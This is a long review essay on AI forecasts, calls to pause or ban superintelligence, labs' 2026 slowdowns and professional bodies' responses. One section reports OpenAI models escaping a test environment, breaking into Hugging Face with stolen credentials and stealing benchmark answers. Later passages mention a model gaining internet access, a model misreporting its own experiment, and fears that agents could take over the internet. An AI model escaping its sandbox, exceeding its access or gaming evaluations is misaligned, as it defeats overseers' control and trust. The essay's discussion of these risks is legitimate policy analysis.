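When something happens that was nearly impossible according to a model, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model, but METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the true figure may be much less surprising than 1.7. Lifland's team also checked the new date with other methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on surveys or data from Anthropic, so they are not independent of each other, and a bias in how the company measures itself could affect them all.

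### How much scepticism is still reasonable?

Pinker's latest contribution, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), concentrates on the end of the story. He opens with the passage in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity with biological weapons, and reminds readers that 2027 is only about six weeks away. But the forecast gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, and the killing comes three years later in the story. A reader can also find that ending absurd and still think the dates for AI research are about right.

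Williams defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He accepts that AI is improving fast, that machines could in principle do anything a brain can, and that people who expected rapid progress have often forecast better than their critics. He doubts that AI will automate its own development within a few years, quickly become superhuman at almost everything, and then transform the world almost at once. Changes that large are rare, so he wants strong evidence before he expects one. But he knows of no conclusive argument against this scenario. At most, he writes, the sceptical arguments show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less even in its abilities, and its effects more gradual than enthusiasts expect.

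Over the past few years, sceptics have most often been proved wrong when they named a task that someone could type into a computer and check, such as counting trophies, saying what happens to an object on a moving table, winning an Olympiad medal or solving a famous problem in mathematics. Their doubts about robots, open-ended work and the speed of economic change have held up much better. Their arguments about experiments, computing power and data have partly held up, since METR has found that AI is already speeding up research, but nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself.

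None of the surviving arguments supports a reliable estimate of how long any delay would be. If adoption is slow or chips are scarce, superintelligence might arrive five years later than Kokotajlo expects, or fifty, and a five-year delay would leave little time to prepare. Williams concludes that sceptics like him must accept that the other side may be right, and that societies should give this possibility heavy weight when they decide what to do.

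## How have researchers answered calls to pause or ban it?

Williams's advice to give the possibility heavy weight could justify anything from more safety research to a complete stop. Since 2023, prominent researchers have signed four public statements about that possibility, each with a different request. The most recent is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed. Other researchers refused to sign such statements and explained why. Some of their objections have held up better than others.

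### Four statements

| Statement | What it asked for | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | No frontier lab paused |
| Sentence on extinction risk, May 2023 | No specific action | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Political leaders quoted it |
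| Call for a prohibition, October 2025 | No superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 32,000 people soon after the launch, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell | No country has banned superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow automated AI development | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan for slowing down in September |

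Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known founders of deep learning, shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. LeCun rejects these warnings, which the other two support.

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories wanted every lab to stop immediately, in a way that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. Somebody added LeCun's name, and he replied that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. Musk signed, but he had set up his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

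Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no policy to object to, so the heads of three competing labs could sign it, as could Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted it to the European Parliament.

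Some people who worry about superintelligence now regret the pause letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he declined to sign it but was glad it existed. He now thinks this was a mistake. In his view, the letter weakened the one-sentence statement that followed, and opponents used it for years to mock anyone who mentioned the danger, as if they must all have wanted a pause in 2023.

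The October 2025 statement is narrower than the pause letter because it covers only superintelligence. Signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to Hardin, Russell said this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text does use the word "prohibition", though, and nobody yet knows how to meet the two conditions for lifting it.

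The institute published a US poll with the statement. In the poll, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since someone can reject the status quo because they want modest rules on chatbots.

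Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but not the later call to prohibit superintelligence. Amodei signed another statement in July 2026, but neither statement required Anthropic to stop anything.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

On 31 March 2023, nine days after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. In a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, they had called the models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, the models string words together by probability without understanding them. The letter cited this paper in its first footnote to support a claim about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", although they had warned in the paper that people would mistake fluent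 text for intelligence.

The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated content. But they thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these proposals and drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, filling the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and holding them accountable for the results of their products.

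The reply claims that language models repeat patterns in text without understanding it, and that people who hear about extinction will care less about exploited workers or biased software. The first claim has aged badly, since a model that only repeated patterns could not have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, the harms the reply lists don't depend on that claim, and a more capable model may make some of them worse. Researchers can test the second claim.

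In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less worried about the harms AI causes now. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. All of them then rated how worried they were about various risks.

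The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. People in every group worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The lack of a drop in worry about immediate harms is meaningful because, with about 1,000 people in each group, researchers would usually detect a difference as small as an eighth of a standard deviation.

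Critics can fairly object that Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern rather than how governments and funders divide limited time and money. A person can worry about two things at once, but a minister may have time for only one AI bill, and a foundation that funds research on extinction has less money for research on discrimination. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, not after years of coverage. But the evidence on researchers is consistent with the experiments. In the UCL survey, conducted more than a year after the pause letter, only about 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. The European Union's 2024 AI Act also covers both hiring software and the most powerful general-purpose models. Anyone who still thinks the warnings crowd out other work would now need evidence from budgets or legislation.

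### Do they serve the companies?

Andrew Ng had earlier compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The same month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

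Licensing could plausibly keep out smaller competitors. If a licence to train large models cost $10 million, a company spending $1 billion on training would hardly notice, but a university group that gives its model away couldn't pay. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* suspected that stories about all-powerful AI are a form of advertising. A company might benefit both by impressing investors and by keeping out competitors.

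These motives can't explain why Hinton gave up his job at Google, or why Russell, a professor who sells no models, has been giving the same warning since 2014. LeCun had an interest too, because he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from the rules he opposed. Motives matter here mainly because the labs hold so much of the evidence that outsiders can't check the companies' claims and have to guess whether the executives are sincere.

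### Could anyone enforce a ban?

In April 2023, LeCun and Ng responded to the pause letter by arguing in an online discussion that a six-month pause was a bad idea. LeCun wanted to regulate products, not research. Ng thought that only governments could stop every team from building larger models, and that halting technologies they did not understand would set a terrible precedent.

Amodei also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in complicated ways, so researchers can learn a great deal from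 them.

This is a good argument about technical research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time to build institutions, such as regulators, auditors and systems for tracking large amounts of computing power. In July 2026, Amodei and more than a thousand others signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately. People could have started on those tools in 2023 without a better model to study.

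Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the 2025 prohibition statement counterproductive. His objection was a more developed version of Ng's. He argued that to ensure nobody builds superintelligence, an organisation would have to monitor all large computing projects and be able to stop any of them. He thought one with so much unchecked power would be worse than the problem. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

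Ball's main worry was the safety condition. He did not see how existing research could continue under a rule that allowed superintelligence only after people had shown it to be safe. If the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever", he wrote, he would have stayed silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, was surprised, because he had assumed that its drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball.

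In the replies Mowshowitz collected, Scott Alexander defended making a general statement first, so that people can see how many others share their view, and working out a plan later. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to carry out. Another respondent noted that, without any central world power, countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe. Many ban human cloning, for example, although nobody expects cloning to earn trillions of dollars.

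Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's position was inconsistent because Krishnan did not expect even AGI soon, and if he was right, a sensible ban on superintelligence would hardly affect AI companies for years. This argument holds only if regulators can tell which projects might produce superintelligence. No known test score identifies them, so a cautious regulator would have to forbid some harmless, useful systems. The closer AI comes to automating its own research, the more such systems a ban would cover. A ban would therefore block more useful work, and be harder to design, than Mowshowitz suggested in 2025, though a late or badly placed limit would also do more damage.

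### The builders' warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown security flaw and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. Hugging Face noticed and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents took part.

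*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development".

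Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with someone independent checking that everyone did. Some signatories went further in the personal comments published with the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

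On September 6, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

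Coxon said that Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible lab, as Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he thought Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. The two men disagreed mainly about whether a worried researcher does more good inside such a company or outside it.

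Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He based this forecast on his own judgement rather than a published model, but readers will be able to check it by September 2027.

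His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could verify what the lab was doing. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

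The order makes sense in Conitzer's game between two developers, because evaluators inside each company can provide the trust that the developers lack. Altman and Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, both supported the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Their support required nothing of them until somebody proposed an actual limit.

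### The September paper

The most detailed of the warnings came on 28 September, when 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark were among them, all writing in a personal capacity.

Chan and colleagues started from what AI already does inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI's systems were routinely doing research tasks that would take its staff days. Chan and colleagues argue that once AI can do this work at an expert level, copies of it could add the equivalent of millions of people to the few thousand who work on frontier AI research today.

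More researchers produce an explosion only if their work keeps yielding large enough gains. The paper measures this with a number *r*, the returns to research effort, which can be read as how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when researchers double their total effort. Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient (2^1.5). That more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. If *r* is 0.8, the software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

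According to 董 (2026), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of *r*, a measure of the returns to research, between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If similar returns continued after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues used imply an *r* of about 1, which is on the boundary, so the conclusion depends heavily on which data researchers choose. Their finding that AI's help is still below the self-sustaining level is compatible with the paper, because it concerns today's AI, which does only part of the research. The paper also describes an explosion as far from certain. Limited computing power, tasks that AI can't automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs could all prevent it, as Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action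 may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

They wanted governments to put auditors inside the companies, limit how fast capabilities grow, and prepare ways to shut down dangerous experiments and verify international agreements. They did not ask for an immediate pause, but they argued for taking these steps early because there may be no time to act once an intelligence explosion begins.

Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is also an author, although the AAAI panel he co-chaired in 2009 doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. The new paper treats an explosion as possible but doesn't predict one, so he may still have some of those doubts. But given Anthropic's figures, he can no longer point to slow, steady progress as a reason not to worry, as he could in 2009.

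### How much the labs slowed down

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work in August after the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. Amodei also proposed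 five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

These are the first delays of this kind that leading labs have announced, and they are short. The 2023 letter called for all labs to pause for at least six months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is presumably because Anthropic continues much of its research in the meantime and its competitors have not agreed to wait. The delay may matter more as a precedent, since other companies can now copy it and governments can ask them why they haven't.

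### Who still objected

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause on the day Coxon resigned. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is a serious objection to stopping alone, and Amodei shares the concern, so he wants to keep export controls on China. The objection is weaker against *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories asked for international tools because they did not expect anyone to stop alone. That month, the US and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

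Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, would like a global agreement to slow AI down but doubts that countries can reach one at present. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), he compares the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, with the Paris Agreement on climate change. The Montreal Protocol worked, he argues, because industry had a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals and switching was fairly cheap. AI looks more like fossil fuels, because the companies have no comparable substitute and would give up a lot of money. Lensen also advises some scepticism about "tech oligarchs", who might be promoting talk of extinction for marketing or to keep out new competitors.

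In Seoul that October, LeCun again rejected both the danger and the slowdown. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the leading company set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place loses less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. Karpf wanted public regulation and Amodei also asked for legislation, so they disagree mostly about how much to trust the companies until such laws exist.

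Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed judging the companies by their lobbying. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require independent audits. Ball had by then joined OpenAI as its head of strategic futures and was warning that people could lose control of AI. When Axios asked him about a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, he said that OpenAI did not have one and that he would prefer it did.

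## What have professional bodies said and done?

A professional body has to speak for its members, whereas Amodei, Ball and LeCun spoke for themselves or their companies. AI researchers disagree about superintelligence, and since 2023 the bodies that have addressed it have mostly produced letters from some of their members, panel reports and meeting notes. In September 2026 a group of mathematicians asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, for a stronger response.

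### The letters of 2023

On 5 April 2023, two weeks after the pause letter, 19 past, present and future presidents of AAAI published a letter on the AAAI website. Francesca Rossi of IBM, the president at the time, signed first. Other signatories included Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, Thomas Dietterich and Ed Feigenbaum, who had been president in 1980. The presidents offered "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". They praised AI's uses in cancer screening, weather prediction and the study of proteins, and acknowledged that it makes errors, gives biased recommendations, threatens privacy, helps bad actors and affects jobs.

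Most of their requests would have helped researchers do more. They wanted governments to fund scientific work on large models, encourage risk assessment and "insightfully regulate applications". They wanted companies to give university researchers access to their models, and to be open about their work on safety and fairness. The pause letter's signatories had wanted to stop the training of larger models, while AAAI's leaders wanted more people to be able to study them. (The two aims are compatible, since a university could have studied GPT-4 during a pause.)

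The letter from AAAI's leaders did not mention superintelligence, AGI, extinction or the pause letter. The closest it came was to encourage AAAI to expand its work on AI's "longer-term effects". Readers could not tell from it whether AAAI's leaders thought AI might kill everyone, although the 2008–09 panel had given a sceptical answer to a similar question.

In July 2023 BCS, the British computing society, published an open letter in which more than 1,300 signatories declared that AI was not an existential threat to humanity. They wrote that it would be "a transformative force for good" if people made the right decisions about its development and use. They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for people who work in AI, with a code of conduct and properly funded regulation.

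They gave no argument for the claim about existential risk, and they weakened it by making a good outcome depend on the right decisions, because readers then need to know how bad the outcome could be after the wrong ones. BCS also grants chartered status to computing professionals, so it was recommending more of something it already supplies. Critics found the same kind of interest suspicious in the frontier labs, though it doesn't make professional standards a bad idea.

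In June 2023, ACM's policy council issued principles for generative AI on topics including limits on deployment, ownership of creative work, personal data and the correction of errors. The first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide to the ethics of autonomous systems, came out in December 2016 and had a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence, but the 2019 edition had no such chapter.

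The Royal Society was cautious too. In November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, the Royal Society (2023) commented that much of the press coverage emphasised risks that "may, or may not, emerge", but acknowledged that senior people in the field, including some of its own Fellows, had raised the alarm about existential risk. The UK's four national academies, including the Society, jointly offered experts to help with "horizon scanning and responding to risks". The following year the Society and the US National Academy of Sciences held a forum on how scientists use AI. Their summary, *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025), describes AI as "ultimately a tool", though people who fear superintelligence doubt that it would remain one.

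### AAAI's panel on the future of AI research

In March 2025 AAAI published a much longer document. Rossi had chosen 24 experienced researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly calls. Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Peter Stone had served on the 2008–09 panel. Stuart Russell, Rodney Brooks and Vincent Conitzer were new. Rossi announced the report at AAAI's 2025 conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

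The panel divided the subject into 17 topics, including reasoning, hardware, sustainability and geopolitics, and wrote a chapter on each (AAAI, 2025). Yoshua Bengio helped with the chapter on AGI, as did Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell. Each chapter had its own team, so Russell's worries and Brooks's doubts could appear in the same report without anyone having to reconcile them. A note at the front attributes the findings to the panel's members, not their employers.

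The AGI chapter describes human-level AI as an old ambition of the field with no agreed definition or test. It lists abilities that early 2025 systems lacked, such as learning continually, planning over long periods and reasoning reliably about cause and effect. It treats safety as part of the research needed for AGI, which the 2023 letter had not discussed.

In the evaluation chapter, the panel argues that ordinary software testing is not enough for AI. Developers can check a conventional program against its specification, but a general-purpose model may receive requests they never imagined. The panel also argues that researchers rely too much on benchmarks and pay too little attention to usability, transparency and adherence to ethical guidelines. Bean and colleagues' review, published later that year, supports much of this criticism.

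Brooks chaired the chapter on perception and reality. It describes how exaggerated claims attract money and attention, then influence which problems researchers choose. He had been scoring his own predictions in public for seven years, and the chapter similarly proposes a repository of predictions for the whole field, which people would regularly check against events.

### What the survey asked

The panel also surveyed the AAAI community and received 475 replies. Sixty-seven percent of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, and most of the rest were in Asia or Europe.

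| What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI | 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed |
| Designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, or pursuing AGI directly | 77% gave priority to the first, 23% to the second |
| Stopping research aimed at AGI until full safety and control mechanisms exist | 70% opposed this |
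| Public ownership of AGI that private companies develop | 82% supported it |
| Whether the perception of AI's capabilities "matches the reality" of research and development | 79% disagreed, including 32% who strongly disagreed |
| Whether a lack of rigour in evaluation is holding back AI research | 75% agreed |

These percentages do not describe all 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. About 260 people (slightly over 55 percent) answered the questions on reasoning, and about 170 (36 percent) answered those on perception. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning questions, the 76 percent could be off by about 5 points either way through chance alone. Self-selection could move it further, since people who choose to answer questions about AGI may have stronger views on it than their colleagues. The panel's introduction gives the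 number of replies but not the response rate, so readers can't judge how large this effect might be.

The 77 percent is also hard to interpret because respondents had to choose between the direct pursuit of AGI and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. Hardly anyone wants AI with an unacceptable balance. A researcher at a frontier lab could sincerely choose the acceptable balance and still try to build AGI, believing that the benefits justify the risks. The answers show that AGI is not most respondents' main goal, but they don't show how much risk respondents would accept.

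Seven in ten respondents to AAAI's survey opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms exist. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence. That proposal differs from the one in the survey, because AGI requires less capability than superintelligence and research covers more than building a system. Even so, the survey result suggests that endorsing anything like a ban would have divided AAAI's members.

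### What the 76 percent leaves open

Respondents gave an opinion about one route to AGI, and gave no date, but journalists and sceptics have often quoted the 76 percent as a verdict on whether AGI is coming. A researcher might think that scaling alone has a 25 percent chance of producing AGI within ten years and that, if it fails, somebody has a 60 percent chance of finding the missing method in the same period. That researcher would answer "unlikely", but would put the overall chance of AGI within ten years at 70 percent (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6).

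"Current approaches" is also vague. While the panel was working, OpenAI had just begun training models to reason at length by reinforcement learning. Some respondents may have counted this as a current approach, and others as the new idea that scaling needed. The same ambiguity applies to systems that use tools, such as a language model that sends its proof to a checker. Respondents also had to supply their own definition of AGI.

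The events of 2026 have not settled whether the 76 percent of respondents who doubted scaling were right, since people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Progress came from larger models, reinforcement learning and tools, so those respondents can point to the other two. But anyone who read the figure as a reason to expect slow progress was mistaken, since AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem within 18 months of the report.

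In the chapter on reasoning, about 62 percent of respondents estimated that at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic AI, the older kind that works with explicit rules and logic. In 2026, language models wrote proofs and Lean, a symbolic system, checked them, which gave the guarantee of correctness that was missing according to the chapter. Whether that counts as half symbolic depends on whether one measures computing power, lines of code or the importance of the check. The panel also wrote that most scientists were pessimistic about solving factual accuracy in the near future. That still looks fair, given how GPT-6 Astra misreported its own experiment in Epoch's test.

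The 79 percent who disagreed that perception matches reality could have meant that the public overestimates AI or that it underestimates AI. Most probably meant that it overestimates AI, because the panel followed up with questions about countering hype. The chapter cited an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that enthusiasm for generative AI had just passed its peak in late 2024. Todd later showed that most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the next 18 months. The gap between perception and reality may still be wide, but in mathematics and programming, at least, people have often underestimated AI. Of the respondents on this topic, 59 percent liked the idea of a public repository of predictions. It would have recorded underestimates as well as overestimates, unlike fact-checking aimed at hype.

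AAAI continued the discussion in December 2025 by releasing a video in which members of the report team debated AGI, the first in a series on selected chapters, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). Some people involved in the report went further on their own. Russell and Bengio called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Horvitz and Bengio later warned about an intelligence explosion.

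### The mathematicians' summer

The strongest request to a professional body came from outside AI, from mathematicians. Much of AI's progress in 2026 was in mathematics, so they could judge it for themselves, and many changed their minds that year.

In January, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on computer-checked proof, was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. In November, he reproduced these remarks in *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) under the heading "Ancient History". He said that AI had "suddenly" become very good at proving theorems and that journals were struggling with the amount of AI-written material. He expected mathematics to survive and thrive.

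In June, mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, which was mainly a warning about hype. According to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), they wrote that AI developers have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and that publicity may misleadingly treat particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning. Ulrike Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, endorsed the declaration. The warning about measurement is a standard point about construct validity and remains correct, but the suspicion that companies were exaggerating their mathematical results no longer held by the end of the summer.

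Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September, about a week after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A week later, more than 7,000 people had signed it. Researchers usually call an AI system misaligned when its goals differ from what people want. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the medallists applied the word to the technology industry, whose aims they thought had diverged from those of mathematics.

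One reply, from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. No single person can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and runs to thousands of pages, but mathematicians accept it. He thought a "village of mathematicians" could interpret AI's proofs in the same way. That would still require enough trained people who want to do it, and a subject in which machines prove the theorems may have trouble recruiting them.

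Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, didn't sign the declaration and explained his decision in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). The post begins with his failed attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, during which he found a pattern in the gaps between cubes. If you start with the cubes and repeatedly take the differences between neighbouring numbers, you reach a constant 6, and if you start with *n*th powers, you reach *n*!. Although he didn't sign, he clearly sees value in people struggling with problems that someone, or something, else could solve.

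### The letter to Paul Nurse

Five days after the medallists' declaration, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and its implications for "humanity and civilisation", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

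They wanted the Society to declare an emergency. According to Коваленко's *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (2026), this meant recognising the emergency publicly and using the Society's authority to press that view on the government and the media. A version for other mathematicians to sign, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), appeared the same day. It had almost 200 names by the following morning and about 500 endorsements beyond the original 42 by November.

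The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* stated near the beginning that none of its signatories had "any significant involvement with AI companies". In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog, Ben Green of Oxford explained why this mattered. He wrote that people who hear about existential risk tend to ask whether the companies are just creating hype or protecting their interests. He argued that mathematicians could see independently that the speed of development was a reason to be very worried. The rule excluded even Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, who supported the letter but had worked with AI companies.

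This was a good answer to the suspicion, raised by Ng and others, that talk of extinction serves the companies, because professors of number theory gain nothing from licensing rules for large models. They could also judge whether the results were real. In the letter they wrote that the leading models had gone in three months from about the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research.

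The signatories' evidence supported only part of their conclusion. A mathematician can tell whether a proof is new and difficult, but that gives little insight into whether an AI system would obey its operators or whether people could stop it. Before the letter, people at AI companies had put the chance of human extinction within ten years at about 10 percent. The signatories relied on them for that part of the argument, despite having declared their independence from them. Their own testimony was about how fast AI was advancing, which matters a great deal in deciding how urgently to act, but the claim of danger needs separate support.

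### A conference in reply

On 29 October the Royal Society held a meeting called *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Green organised it with Jonathan Keating, also of Oxford. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that about 300 people filled the Society's London building and another 700 took part online. She doubted whether a conference was the response the 42 signatories had in mind.

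Green opened it by saying there could be a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat", as Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports. The speakers discussed using AI to make discoveries and check proofs, the importance of human understanding, and what AI means for publishing, recognition and young researchers. They also covered recent results in number theory.

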